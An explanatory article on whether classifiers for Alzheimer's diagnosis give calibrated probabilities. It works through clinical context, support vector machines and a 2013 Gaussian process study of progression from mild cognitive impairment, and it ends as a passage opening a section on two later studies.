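# Calibrated probabilities in computer-aided Alzheimer's diagnosis where no specialist is at hand

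## Alzheimer's diagnosis without a specialist, and what a probability adds

In computer-aided diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, software uses a brain scan or other tests to suggest whether a patient has the disease or will develop it. The software is usually a classifier, a program that learns from patients doctors have already diagnosed and then sorts new patients into the same groups. Some classifiers return only a label, such as "Alzheimer's", while others attach a probability to it. The probability matters most to a doctor or nurse who cannot judge the scan but must decide whether to rely on the suggestion or refer the patient.

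### The disease and its stages

Alzheimer's disease slowly destroys nerve cells in the brain. Its two hallmarks are clumps of a protein fragment, beta-amyloid, outside the cells and tangles of another protein, tau, inside them. Alzheimer's is one of several diseases that cause dementia, a set of symptoms, including loss of memory, language and judgement, severe enough to interfere with daily life. *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (Alzheimer's Association, 2026), the annual report of a US charity, estimates that 7.4 million Americans live with dementia due to Alzheimer's and attributes 60% to 80% of all dementia cases to the disease.

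Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a stage between normal ageing and dementia in which a person has measurable memory or thinking problems that do not yet disrupt daily life. Some people with MCI remain stable for years, while others develop Alzheimer's dementia. Developing it within a stated period is called progression. Many classifiers are designed to predict progression, which is harder than recognising existing dementia.

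Criteria from 2024 divide the disease into stages numbered 0 to 6. Stage 3 corresponds roughly to mild cognitive impairment (MCI), and stages 4 to 6 are mild, moderate and severe dementia. People in stage 1 have the brain changes but no symptoms. These changes begin 20 years or more before memory loss, and some people stay in stage 1 for life, so a test can find Alzheimer's pathology in someone who will never have dementia.

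The stage at diagnosis now affects treatment. The drugs lecanemab and donanemab remove amyloid from the brain and may slow decline, but US regulators have approved them only for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia whose raised amyloid has been confirmed by a test. Patients diagnosed after that stage lose the option. A wrong diagnosis of Alzheimer's may also leave the real cause of a patient's symptoms untreated. The Alzheimer's Association lists depression, thyroid problems, vitamin deficiencies and medication side effects among the causes that can be reversible.

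### How a specialist reaches a diagnosis

No single test is enough to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. *Applying Automated MR-Based Diagnostic Methods to the Memory Clinic* (Klöppel, Peter and colleagues, 2015) describes the routine at a dementia clinic in Freiburg, Germany. Doctors there took a medical history, did a neurological examination, asked relatives what had changed, ran a battery of cognitive tests and ordered a structural brain scan. Some patients also had blood tests. The doctors arranged further imaging or spinal fluid analysis only if they were still unsure.

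Cognitive tests measure how far memory, language and attention have declined. Combined with an account of how the patient copes at home, they separate normal ageing from MCI and MCI from dementia, but they are weak evidence about the cause. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows the brain's anatomy. It can rule out a tumour or a build-up of fluid, and it shows atrophy, the loss of brain volume, which is faster in Alzheimer's disease but also occurs in healthy old people. Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive tracer to map amyloid, tau or glucose consumption in the brain, depending on the tracer. Laboratories can also measure amyloid and tau directly in spinal fluid, and some newer tests measure them in blood.

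PET and spinal fluid tests come closest to measuring the disease process itself. MRI is far more common in routine work, and most classifiers in this field take MRI scans as input. Klöppel and colleagues point out that the diagnostic value of imaging depends heavily on the radiologist's experience, which may be limited outside specialised centres, where most patients are diagnosed.

Even good clinical diagnoses are often incomplete. The Alzheimer's Association cites an autopsy study of 447 older people whose dementia had been attributed to Alzheimer's while they were alive. Only 3% had Alzheimer's alone, 82% had it with at least one other dementia, and 15% had a different type of dementia.

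### Who makes the diagnosis

In most of the 38 countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a general practitioner (GP) gives a first, indicative diagnosis and a specialist, who may be a neurologist, geriatrician or psychiatrist, confirms it. This finding, reported in *Evolving national dementia policies in the OECD* (Kim, Rauet-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026), comes from interviews and national guidelines.

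The second step often doesn't happen. *Role of PCPs in diagnosing dementia in traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage* (Haye, Jacobson and Zissimopoulos, 2025) reports that primary care providers make most initial dementia diagnoses in the United States. The most detailed count is old and comes from the USC Schaeffer Center's *Longitudinal analysis of dementia diagnosis and specialty care*. It covered 226,604 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, who were first diagnosed with dementia in 2008 or 2009. Doctors who were not dementia specialists had diagnosed 85% of them, often with "unspecified dementia". Five years later, only 36% had seen a specialist.

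In the Netherlands, by contrast, memory clinics make more than 60% of dementia diagnoses. Yet *Diagnostic information in GP referral letters to a memory clinic* found that Dutch GPs' letters often already named the criteria for dementia correctly, and that nearly two-thirds of the older patients with dementia needed no additional tests at the clinic. A GP who has known a patient for years can often recognise dementia. The American label "unspecified" suggests that the cause is harder to identify, and a scan classifier is meant to help with that.

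Many GPs would like more help than they can get. In a 2019 survey by the Alzheimer's Association, 39% of US primary care doctors were never or only sometimes comfortable diagnosing dementia. More than half (55%) said their area had too few specialists, as did 71% of those in rural areas. In county data from 2020, between 34% and 59% of Americans aged 65 and over live where there may be a shortage, depending on how many specialists older people are assumed to need. The country had 7,454 certified geriatricians in 2021, against an estimated need of almost 24,000.

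The World Federation of Neurology's *Global Status Report on Neurology* (2025) quotes a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that low-income countries have up to 82 times fewer neurologists per 100,000 people than high-income ones. The estimate has gaps, since only 102 of the WHO's 194 member states contributed to the report behind it (UN News, 2025), but the difference would still be large even if the ratio were well off.

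Patients who do get a referral then wait. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Survey of Memory Assessment Services in England, Wales and Jersey 2025* (2026) found a median of 137 days from referral to dementia diagnosis across the 111 services that supplied the figure, five days more than in the previous audit. The shortest wait was 12 days and the longest 1,044. National guidance from 2018 proposed six weeks for most patients. In the United States, patients with all kinds of neurological conditions waited an average of 34 days from referral to a first visit with a neurologist, and 18% waited more than 90 days, according to MedLink Neurology's *What is the average wait time to see a neurologist*. These figures aren't directly comparable with the survey's, which measure the time to a dementia diagnosis. Patients also face delays before referral. *Time to Diagnosis in Dementia* (Kusoro, Roche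 and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies and put the average time from first symptoms to diagnosis at 3.5 years.

Referring everyone to a specialist is a poor substitute for identifying who needs one, because not every referral leads to an assessment. *A Stakeholder-Engaged Process to Design and Implement the Assessment of Cognitive Complaints* cites evidence that patients complete fewer than half of specialist referrals for such complaints.

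### Classifiers and their training data

In 2008 a team at University College London reported that a computer could distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people on MRI scans with up to 96% accuracy. Richard Frackowiak, who led the team, recommended the method for parts of the world short of trained clinicians, according to Digital Health's *Alzheimer's diagnosis more effective with IT* (2008). But the accuracy figure describes a group of patients, so a GP can't use it to tell which individual diagnoses are wrong.

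The workhorse of this research was the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups by a boundary. Ayhan and Raghavan (2017), in *Multiple Kernel Learning and Automatic Subspace Relevance Determination for High-dimensional Neuroimaging Data*, give its decision rule. For a new scan x it is

label = sign( Σ yᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b )

Here xᵢ is a training scan, and yᵢ is +1 if that scan came from a patient with the disease and −1 if it did not. The function k measures how similar two scans are. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset b. The sum inside the brackets is a score, and only its sign determines the label, so patients with scores of 0.1 and 4 are both labelled "Alzheimer's". The score ranks the two patients, but a doctor cannot interpret it as a chance of disease.

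Engineers can convert the score afterwards by fitting an S-shaped curve that turns scores into numbers between 0 and 1. Ayhan and Raghavan call this ad hoc and prefer a Gaussian process classifier, which infers a distribution over possible scores for each patient and averages over it to give a probability. They object to how the curve produces a probability, but only a comparison with outcomes can show whether its numbers, or those of a Gaussian process, are right.

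Most of these classifiers were trained on data from a single source, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). This US public-private partnership began in 2003, and its public database holds scans, cognitive tests, genetic data and spinal fluid results from participants it followed over years. Klöppel and colleagues describe these participants as typical of people who join drug trials, who differ from the people who come to a clinic. Studies of this kind excluded patients with stroke, Parkinson's disease, alcohol-related brain damage or depression, and researchers often dropped poor-quality scans, but an ordinary clinic sees all of these. Such a mismatch between the patients or scanners in training and those in use is called distribution shift.

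Researchers score a classifier against a reference diagnosis, which usually comes from experts and is seldom confirmed by autopsy. In Freiburg, a panel made the reference diagnosis for patients with dementia, using all the available data. For patients with MCI, the reference was what happened to them later. The panel had seen the MRI scans, so its diagnoses were not independent of the evidence the classifier used, which weakens the comparison. The classifier's training data also had a weakness, because only some of the diagnoses were supported by PET or spinal fluid.

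Experts in different places may also use different diagnostic thresholds. Among 94 British services in the survey by the Royal College of Psychiatrists, MCI accounted for between 0% and 63% of all diagnoses of MCI or dementia, although inconsistent coding probably explains part of that range. So when a classifier gives a patient an 80% probability of Alzheimer's, the usual tests of the classifier can show at most an 80% chance that experts like those who made the reference diagnosis would also diagnose Alzheimer's. They do not show how likely a pathologist is to find the disease.

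### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Published results mostly use three measures, which are sensitivity, specificity and the AUC (area under the curve). Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the disease whom the classifier labels correctly, and specificity is the proportion of patients without it whom the classifier labels correctly. Both depend on the cut-off between the two labels. The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so it doesn't depend on a cut-off. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. This ability to rank patients is called discrimination.

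None of the three gives the chance that a particular label is right, because that also depends on prevalence, the proportion of a clinic's patients who have the condition. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, then in a research sample of 1,000 people, half of them with Alzheimer's, the classifier labels 450 people correctly as "Alzheimer's" and 50 wrongly, so 90% of its "Alzheimer's" labels are right. Among 1,000 patients of whom only 100 have the disease, it labels 90 correctly as "Alzheimer's" and 90 wrongly, so only half of those labels are right.

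### Calibration

A GP with one patient in the room needs the chance that this patient has the disease. A classifier's probabilities are calibrated when they agree with observed frequencies: of the patients given 80%, about 80% have the condition, and likewise for every other value. In symbols,

P(disease | stated probability = p) = p

Good discrimination does not guarantee calibrated probabilities. If one classifier gives four patients probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and another gives the same four 90%, 93%, 96% and 99%, both rank the patients identically and so have the same AUC, but at most one can be calibrated. Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026), in *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, make the general point that accuracy and AUC do not show whether probabilities are reliable.

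Calibration alone does not make a program useful for diagnosis. If 40% of a clinic's patients have Alzheimer's, a program that gives every patient a probability of 40% is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

Confidence is a third property, easily mistaken for the other two. It is how close a stated probability is to 0 or 1, whether or not that is justified. The second classifier above is more confident, but if only half of its patients have the disease, its probabilities are badly wrong.

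Suppose a GP who cannot read MRI scans puts two patients' scans through a classifier, which labels both "Alzheimer's", one with a probability of 55% and the other with 95%. An SVM without a conversion to probabilities would have given both patients the same output. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 45 of every 100 patients like the first do not have the disease, so the sensible course is to refer that patient or order another test. About 5 of every 100 patients like the second do not have it, so the GP might reasonably begin to plan care, depending on how much harm a mistake would do.

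Suppose instead that the classifier is overconfident, and only 70 of every 100 patients given 95% have the disease. The GP sees the same two numbers and acts on them as before, so 30 in 100 of the apparently safe diagnoses are wrong. A specialist looking at the scan might notice that the pattern of atrophy fits another disease, but the GP has no such check. Underconfidence also does harm. If patients given 55% have the disease 95% of the time, the GP sends people with a nearly certain diagnosis into a queue that typically lasts more than four months in Britain.

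### Two sources of uncertainty

A probability of 55% can arise in two ways. In the first, patients with and without Alzheimer's look alike on the test. Hippocampal sclerosis, for example, shrinks a part of the brain that is central to memory, and doctors often mistake it for Alzheimer's. If half the people with a certain pattern of atrophy have one disease and half the other, more MRI training data will not separate them. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Chen and colleagues describe it as irreducible, which is true only if the input stays the same. Adding a PET scan or a spinal fluid test may well distinguish the two groups.

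In the second case, the model was trained on few patients like this one. A 58-year-old who has had a stroke resembles almost nobody in ADNI. An experienced neurologist may find the scan clear, and a classifier with suitable training data might classify it easily. The model's uncertainty here is epistemic, which means it comes from limited knowledge, and it can grow under distribution shift.

The two call for different remedies, and a single percentage does not show which one is present. The second is also dangerous because a classifier that does not account for it may not return 55%. An SVM with a straight boundary gives its largest scores to the scans furthest from that boundary, including scans that are far away only because they are unusual. A curve that converts scores into probabilities then turns such a score into something like 95%, so a patient with an unusual scan can appear to be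 among the most certain cases.

For the same reason, probabilities that are well calibrated across a whole sample can still be poorly calibrated for some kinds of patient in it. If they are too high for people with a previous stroke and too low for everyone else, the errors can cancel in the average.

### The argument to be tested

In a clinic without a specialist, the staff cannot check the classifier's answer against the scan, so any signal that a case needs an expert must come with the output itself. A probability can serve as that signal, but only if it is accurate. If the classifier reports 95% when it should report 55%, the staff won't make a referral that the lower figure would have prompted.

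A clinic that can refer only a fixed number of patients each month could send those about whom the classifier is least certain. For that it needs only a correct ranking of uncertainty, not calibrated probabilities. It does need calibration to estimate how many errors remain among the patients it keeps, or to weigh the harm of a missed diagnosis against the cost of a referral. The probabilities must also be calibrated for the clinic's own patients, and there is little published evidence on this. In a 2025 review of 44 deep-learning studies of Alzheimer's disease, which Chen and colleagues cite, only 15.9% reported a test on data from outside the original source.

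## A Gaussian process that predicts progression to Alzheimer's dementia

Gaussian processes entered this field in the early 2010s as an alternative to the SVM. *Probabilistic prediction of Alzheimer's disease from multimodal image data with Gaussian processes* (Young, 2015), a doctoral thesis from University College London, gives a full account of a study that Young and his colleagues published in 2013. They wanted to predict which patients with MCI would progress to Alzheimer's dementia within three years, and to attach a probability to each prediction. Their accuracy is now of historical interest, but the study is still useful because its classifier is simple enough to follow from scan to percentage, and because they compared the percentages with what happened to the patients.

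Young's group had already tried the Gaussian process on an easier problem, telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy older people by their MRI scans. On 40 people it discriminated almost as well as the SVM, with an AUC of 0.888 against 0.890, and the SVM also misclassified everyone whom the Gaussian process misclassified.

### Patients and data

All the participants came from ADNI. The researchers trained the classifier on 73 healthy people and 63 patients with Alzheimer's dementia, and tested it on 143 patients with MCI. Within three years, 47 of the 143 had progressed, 43 of them in the first two years, and the other 96 had not.

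The training set contained no patients with MCI, because the researchers expected those about to progress to already look more like Alzheimer's patients, and stable ones more like healthy people. In preliminary work, this had given substantially better results than training on MCI patients directly. But the classifier was trained only to distinguish people with Alzheimer's dementia from healthy people, and the researchers used its output to predict something it had not been trained on, whether a patient would progress within three years.

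The study also left out seven people whose MCI diagnosis had later changed back to healthy. A clinic cannot do that, because nobody knows at the first visit who will recover. Counting those seven as patients who did not progress would have lowered the proportion progressing from 33% to 31%.

The classifier combined three types of data. Software turned each MRI scan into a map of grey matter density, restricted to ten regions on each side of the brain that Alzheimer's is known to affect, including the hippocampus and parts of the temporal lobe. PET scans measured the average glucose consumption in each anatomical region. A blood sample showed which variants of the ApoE gene the patient had in their two copies; ε4 raises the risk of Alzheimer's, and ε2 gives some protection. For a smaller group, which included 72 of the MCI patients, the researchers could add amyloid and tau levels from spinal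 fluid.

### From similarity to a probability

The similarity function k in the SVM's decision rule is called a kernel, and a Gaussian process classifier starts from one too. Young's kernel multiplies the two patients' measurements together feature by feature and adds up the products, separately for each type of data, and then takes a weighted sum:

k(x, x′) = α₁ (x · x′ for MRI) + α₂ (x · x′ for PET) + α₃ (x · x′ for ApoE) + β

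The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ determine how much each type of data counts, and β is a constant. The kernel is called linear because the resulting score is a weighted sum of the patient's measurements plus an offset.

The model gives each patient an unobserved score f. A high score means that the patient probably has the disease, and the sigmoid function σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ) turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. The prior is the assumption, made before taking any diagnosis into account, that the scores of any group of patients follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, in which the covariance of two patients' scores is k(x, x′). Under this prior, similar patients probably have similar scores, which may be high or low.

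Training updates the prior with the known diagnoses. If yᵢ is +1 for a training patient with Alzheimer's and −1 for a healthy one, Bayes' theorem gives

p(scores | diagnoses) ∝ p(scores) × σ(y₁f₁) × σ(y₂f₂) × … × σ(yₙfₙ)

The model then gives more weight to sets of scores that fit the diagnoses. The resulting distribution has no exact formula, so programs approximate it with a Gaussian. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, used the Laplace approximation, and Young used a more accurate method, expectation propagation.

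For a new patient the model then gives a mean m and a variance v for the hidden score. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, the standard textbook, derive both, and Bortolussi, in *Gaussian Processes*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the derivation. With the Laplace approximation they are

m = Σ k(xᵢ, x) (tᵢ − pᵢ)

v = k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹ k

In the formula for the mean, tᵢ is 1 if training patient i has the disease and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability that the trained model assigns to that patient. Each training patient raises or lowers the new patient's score in proportion to the similarity between the two patients, and has a larger effect if the model fits that training patient badly. The sum has the same form as the score of an SVM.

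The variance has no counterpart in an SVM. Its first term, k(x, x), is the uncertainty before training, and the second term is the amount by which the training patients reduce it. K contains the similarities among the training patients, k (without brackets) contains their similarities to the new patient, and W is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the new patient resembles nobody in the training set, the second term is close to zero and almost all the original uncertainty remains.

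Suppose the model has a single training patient, who has Alzheimer's, that the prior variance is 4 for everyone, and that the kernel gives a similarity of 3 between this patient and a new one. The most probable score for the training patient is then about 1.04, which corresponds to a probability of 0.74. The new patient's mean is 3 × (1 − 0.74), or about 0.78, and the variance falls from 4 to 3.0. The formula in the next part converts this mean and variance into a probability of 63%. For another new patient, with a similarity of only 0.5, the variance is 3.97 and the probability is 52%. Both probabilities would be 50% without the training patient, so the diagnosed case changes the prediction much more for the similar patient.

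### The same label with a different probability

The last step is to pass the score through the sigmoid. The obvious way is to take the mean and compute σ(m), but that would discard the variance. A Gaussian process classifier instead averages the sigmoid over all the scores the patient might have:

P(disease) = ∫ σ(f) N(f | m, v) df

where N(f | m, v) is the Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v. This integral has no exact solution either, but there is a good approximation, which Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use in their analysis of neural networks:

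P(disease) ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

Suppose two patients' scores both have a mean of 2. The first patient resembles many training patients, so the variance is 0.1 and the square root is 1.02. The input to the sigmoid is 2/1.02 = 1.96, which gives a probability of about 0.88. If the second patient resembles few training patients and the variance is 4, the square root is 1.60, the input is 2/1.60 = 1.25, and the probability is about 0.78.

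The probability falls because the sigmoid is curved. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2, so the second patient's score could easily be 0 or 4. A score of 0 corresponds to 50% and a score of 4 to 98%. The lower score reduces the probability by 38 percentage points, while the higher score raises it by only 10, so spreading the score out brings the average probability closer to 50%.

A larger variance can't pull the average past 50%, though. A positive mean always gives a probability above one half, and with a mean of 2 and a variance of 25 it is still 0.65. Kristiadi and colleagues prove this for the approximation and regard it as an advantage, because accounting for uncertainty this way changes no labels and so can't reduce accuracy. For the same reason, accuracy can't be used to judge whether the variance was any good. Both patients above are labelled "Alzheimer's", but a clinic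 that refers everyone whose more likely diagnosis has a probability below 80% would keep the first and refer the second.

A patient with a mean of 1.25 and almost no variance gets the same probability, 0.78, as the one with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, although only the second is unlike most of the training set. Software could separate the two kinds of uncertainty by reporting m and v alongside the probability, since it has to compute them anyway.

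### How training sets the kernel

The probabilities depend on the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ and the constant β. If all the weights are large, the prior allows large scores, and probabilities near 0 and 1 become common. If they are small, everybody stays close to the middle. An engineer could choose them by hand or try out a grid of values, but a Gaussian process offers a way to set them from the training data. For each candidate setting θ, the program calculates how probable the observed diagnoses were under the prior:

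p(diagnoses | θ) = ∫ p(diagnoses | scores) p(scores | θ) d(scores)

This quantity is the marginal likelihood, and training searches for the θ that makes it largest.

At first sight this might seem to favour the most flexible model, but it doesn't. Consider Young's 136 training patients. If every weight and β are zero, every score is zero and every diagnosis has a probability of one half, so the full set of diagnoses has a probability of 1 in 2¹³⁶. Enormous weights do badly for a different reason. The model then expects extreme scores but cannot say in advance which patients will have high ones, and it spreads its probability over a great many possible sets of diagnoses, leaving little for the set that occurred. The best setting lies in between, where similarity predicts diagnosis about as strongly as it does in the training data. In regression, where the target is a number such as a test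 score, the trade-off is visible in the formula itself:

log p(y | θ) = −½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log|C| + constant

Here y contains the observed numbers and C is the kernel matrix with measurement noise added. The first term rewards fit and the second penalises complexity.

This made it practical to combine several types of data, because Young could fit all the weights at once without setting patients aside to tune them. Williams and Barber describe a refinement that gives each input its own setting, which shrinks for an irrelevant measurement until that measurement no longer affects the prediction.

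The search can stop at a setting that is better than similar settings but not the best overall, although Young reports that results are usually good in practice. The program also treats the chosen setting as certain. Williams and Barber instead average over many plausible settings, which is slower but accounts for uncertainty about which setting is right. With only 136 training patients, ignoring this uncertainty could make the probabilities somewhat too confident.

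### Accuracy and the comparison with an SVM

The researchers reported a slightly unusual measure of accuracy, the proportion of correct labels at the cut-off where sensitivity and specificity were closest, and called it balanced accuracy. They did not use a cut-off of 50% because the classifier was trained on Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, so its 50% point would not necessarily separate progressing from stable MCI. To avoid overstating accuracy, they chose the cut-off for each patient using only the other 142.

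| Data | Gaussian process | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 61.5% | 58.7% |
| PET | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| MRI, PET and ApoE | 74.1% | 67.8% |

With all three types of data, the Gaussian process labelled 106 of the 143 patients correctly and had an AUC of 0.795. It did significantly better than with MRI alone (p = 0.016) or PET alone (p = 0.025). In the smaller group with spinal fluid measurements, adding them left balanced accuracy unchanged at 72.2%. A possible reason, Young suggests, is that about a third of the healthy participants had a high amyloid load and may have been in an early stage of the disease.

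The SVM labelled 97 patients correctly, nine fewer than the Gaussian process. If the two methods were equally accurate, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time (p = 0.151). Young calls the advantage "clear and consistent" because it appeared in all three experiments that combined several types of data. But the patients with spinal fluid measurements were a subset of the larger group, so the experiments do little to confirm the advantage independently. In this study, the Gaussian process was about as accurate as an SVM and possibly better.

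If the Gaussian process's advantage was real, at least part of it probably came from how its weights were chosen. When the researchers chose them by trying out a grid of values, as they had to do for the SVM, its balanced accuracy fell to 70.6%, which removed more than half of its lead. The SVM's reported figure was the best of several variants, which helped it in the comparison, but the researchers left its main training parameter at the default, which may have hurt it.

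With a cut-off of 50%, the Gaussian process classified 69.9% of the patients correctly. Calling every patient stable would have been correct for 67.1%, but would have missed everyone who progressed. No clinic could have relied on the labels alone in 2013, so it matters more whether the probabilities showed which labels were doubtful.

### The probability as a risk score

Young and his colleagues treated each patient's probability as a risk score for progression. A patient either progresses or does not, so one outcome cannot show whether a predicted risk of 70% was accurate. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into eight equal intervals, grouped the MCI patients by interval, and compared each interval's midpoint with the proportion of its patients who had progressed.

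The raw probabilities were too high. The sensitivity and specificity at the 50% cut-off imply that 70 patients received a probability above 50% and that 37 of them (53%) progressed. Well-calibrated probabilities would produce a proportion that low only if nearly all 70 were just above 50%.

Young attributes the bias to the training set. MCI patients' scans and other measurements are somewhat closer to those of Alzheimer's patients than to those of healthy people. The difference between the two questions probably also contributed. A patient whose brain already resembles that of someone with Alzheimer's may progress in the fourth year, but this study would count that patient as stable.

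To correct the bias, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, again leaving out each patient in turn. This S-shaped curve converted the raw probability into the observed chance of progression, much as Platt scaling does for SVM scores. After the correction, most intervals lay close to the diagonal, where predicted and observed risk are equal, and those far from it contained only one or two patients.

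This was encouraging, but 143 patients is a small sample for such a check. The best classifier's patients fell into seven of the eight intervals, in groups of 2 to 43. In a group of 18 with a true risk of 50%, chance typically moves the observed proportion by about 12 percentage points. Calibration errors of that size could have gone unnoticed, and they are large enough to change a referral decision.

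The correction also needed patients with MCI whose outcomes after three years were known. ADNI had such patients, but a clinic that starts using a classifier today will have none for three years. Until then, it has to take the correction from a research sample and assume that its own patients progress at similar rates.

Young's thesis mentions that the probabilities might be used to defer uncertain cases to another classifier or a human expert, an approach called a "reject option". The published accuracy, however, is for all 143 patients, with nobody deferred.

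### Scans unlike the training data

For a clinic without a specialist, the most worrying case is a patient very different from anyone in the training set. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) gives the ideal prediction for such inputs as equal probability for every class, or 50% each when there are two. Whether a Gaussian process achieves this depends on its kernel.

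A popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = a² exp( −‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ² )

Similarity depends on the distance between two patients' measurements and shrinks rapidly once that distance exceeds the length ℓ. For a patient far from all the training patients, every similarity is practically zero. By the formulas above, the mean then returns to zero and the variance to a², so the probability returns to its prior value. This is 50% in the simplest version, or nearer to the proportion of training patients with the disease if the model includes a constant offset. In either case, the classifier doesn't give a strong answer for a patient unlike any in its training data.

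Young's study used the linear kernel, which behaves differently. Suppose that a patient's measurements all become s times as large. The mean of the score is then s times as large and the variance s² times as large, if the constant β is ignored. The approximation becomes

P(disease) ≈ σ( sm / √(1 + πs²v/8) )

As s grows, the 1 under the square root becomes negligible, s cancels, and the probability levels off at σ( m / √(πv/8) ). This limit depends on the patient's starting mean and variance and need not be near 50%.

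The two patients from the earlier example show how much it can vary:

| Starting point | s = 1 | s = 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, variance 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| Mean 2, variance 4 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

In both rows the classifier's confidence rises as the measurements move further from the training set, and for the patient in the first row it ends up close to 100%. An SVM score passed through a fixed curve would approach 100% in both cases, so the Gaussian process offers some protection against overconfidence, but very little in the first row.

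The effect of an unusual scan also depends on the direction in which it differs from the training data. If a scan contains a pattern that is entirely absent from the training data, a linear kernel gives it the same similarity to each training patient as it would without the pattern. The mean therefore stays the same, but the variance increases. Adding 25 to the variance of the patient in the first row would lower the probability from 0.88 to about 0.65. So a linear kernel can respond sensibly to a wholly new pattern but badly to an exaggerated version of a familiar one. The exaggerated version is a realistic danger in Alzheimer's diagnosis, because a classifier trained only on healthy people and Alzheimer's patients could treat the very small hippocampus of someone with hippocampal sclerosis as very strong evidence of Alzheimer's.

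Even with a squared-exponential kernel, the variance can be low for an unusual patient, because the kernel measures distance only in the data it receives. For example, a patient whose memory problems are caused by depression or a medicine may have an ordinary-looking scan. The patient is then close to many training cases as measured by the kernel, so the variance is low.

### When a Gaussian process is calibrated

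Bayes' theorem guarantees that a Gaussian process gives calibrated probabilities, averaged over many draws from its prior, when three conditions hold: patients' real scores are such a draw, their diagnoses follow from those scores through the sigmoid, and the program computes the probabilities exactly. Any of these conditions can fail with real patients, so a method built on probability theory can still give miscalibrated probabilities.

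With the linear kernel, the hidden score is a weighted sum of the measurements. If atrophy and low glucose consumption were each fairly harmless alone but together almost always led to dementia, no weighted sum could represent this. The probabilities would then be too low for patients with both and too high for some others.

With a sigmoid, the predicted probability of Alzheimer's approaches 100% as the score grows. But Young cites a comparison with autopsies in which at least 10% of standard clinical diagnoses of Alzheimer's were wrong, with large differences between centres. If one label in ten is wrong regardless of the scan, even a patient with the clearest signs has only a 90% chance of carrying the label "Alzheimer's", so a model that approaches 100% for such patients is overconfident.

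Adding training data does not necessarily reveal such problems. According to Bortolussi, a pitfall of Gaussian process prediction is that every added observation reduces the uncertainty everywhere, which makes the method vulnerable to outliers. In regression with fixed kernel settings, the variance depends on the training patients' input features but not on their outcomes, so two nearly identical patients reduce it by the same amount whether their outcomes are the same or opposite.

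The relation between measurements and outcome must also be the same in new patients as in the training patients. The 2013 study deliberately broke this condition by training on one population and testing on another, and the raw probabilities came out too high. Comparing the predictions with outcomes revealed this error, which the model's calculations did not show.

The method works well where its assumptions do fit. In *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*, Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018) generated artificial data from a known probability function, so they could compare predictions with the true probabilities. They trained three kinds of classifier on 1,000 randomly drawn training sets of each size. The Gaussian process classifier approached the true probabilities faster than a classifier without a prior, and its predictions varied less from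 one training set to the next. Their experiments on other data also supported the view that Gaussian process classifiers are calibrated, but they knew of no earlier empirical studies of the question. Young's test with eight intervals was a small study of that kind, but people had generally expected these classifiers to be calibrated, and few had measured it.

### Later work on progression

In later chapters of the thesis, Young moved away from diagnostic labels, partly because so many of them may be wrong. He instead trained Gaussian processes to predict a number and then used that number to separate progressing from stable MCI. Predicting how fast the brain would shrink over a year gave a balanced accuracy of 74.6%. Predicting the score on the mini-mental state examination, a short cognitive test, gave nearly 82% for people with PET scans and nearly 80% with MRI alone, from a much larger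 ADNI sample of up to 1,184 people.

Those results varied greatly with the strength of the MRI scanner's magnet, even when the classifier used only PET data, so the MRI images cannot explain the difference. ADNI used stronger magnets for the people it recruited later, and it is more likely that the accuracy changed because those people were different.

Other researchers developed the idea of predicting the disease's course over time. *Personalized Gaussian Processes for Future Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease Progression* (2017) fitted forecasts to individual patients, which is difficult in ADNI because different people lack different measurements. Harahap et al. (2026) still use Gaussian process regression, with an optimised kernel, on several types of Alzheimer's data. This regression gives an expected value and a range around it. A doctor may find a forecast of someone's test score useful,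 but turning it into a probability of progression requires working out which scores lead to which diagnoses.

*Nonlinear biomarker interactions in conversion from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease* (Popescu, Whittington and colleagues, 2020) applies a more flexible model to the question Young's study addressed in 2013. It uses ADNI data on 48 patients who progressed within three years and 158 who did not. The model's kernel can represent interactions between measurements, which a weighted sum cannot. Every measure in the model added information, including the spinal fluid measurements, which had added none in Young's study.

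*A similarity-based approach to leverage multi-cohort medical data* matches each new patient against known cases from several research cohorts and reports a weighted mean of their diagnoses, in which similar cases count for more. This is easy to explain to a doctor, but the weighted mean is not necessarily a calibrated probability. Milios and colleagues examined a closely related shortcut, which codes diagnoses as 0 and 1 and fits them by ordinary Gaussian process regression. It is fast and classifies accurately, but its outputs can fall below 0 or above 1 and need a separate calibration step before they can be read as probabilities.

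## Two Gaussian process studies that left calibration untested

Young and his colleagues compared their probabilities with what happened to the patients. Two later studies used Gaussian process classifiers on other brain scans and recommended the classifiers partly because they give probabilities, but neither study checked whether the probabilities were right. One had too few patients to check. The other had plenty of scans, but it treated confident probabilities as a good sign in themselves and almost certainly tested its classifiers on people whose other scans were in the training data.

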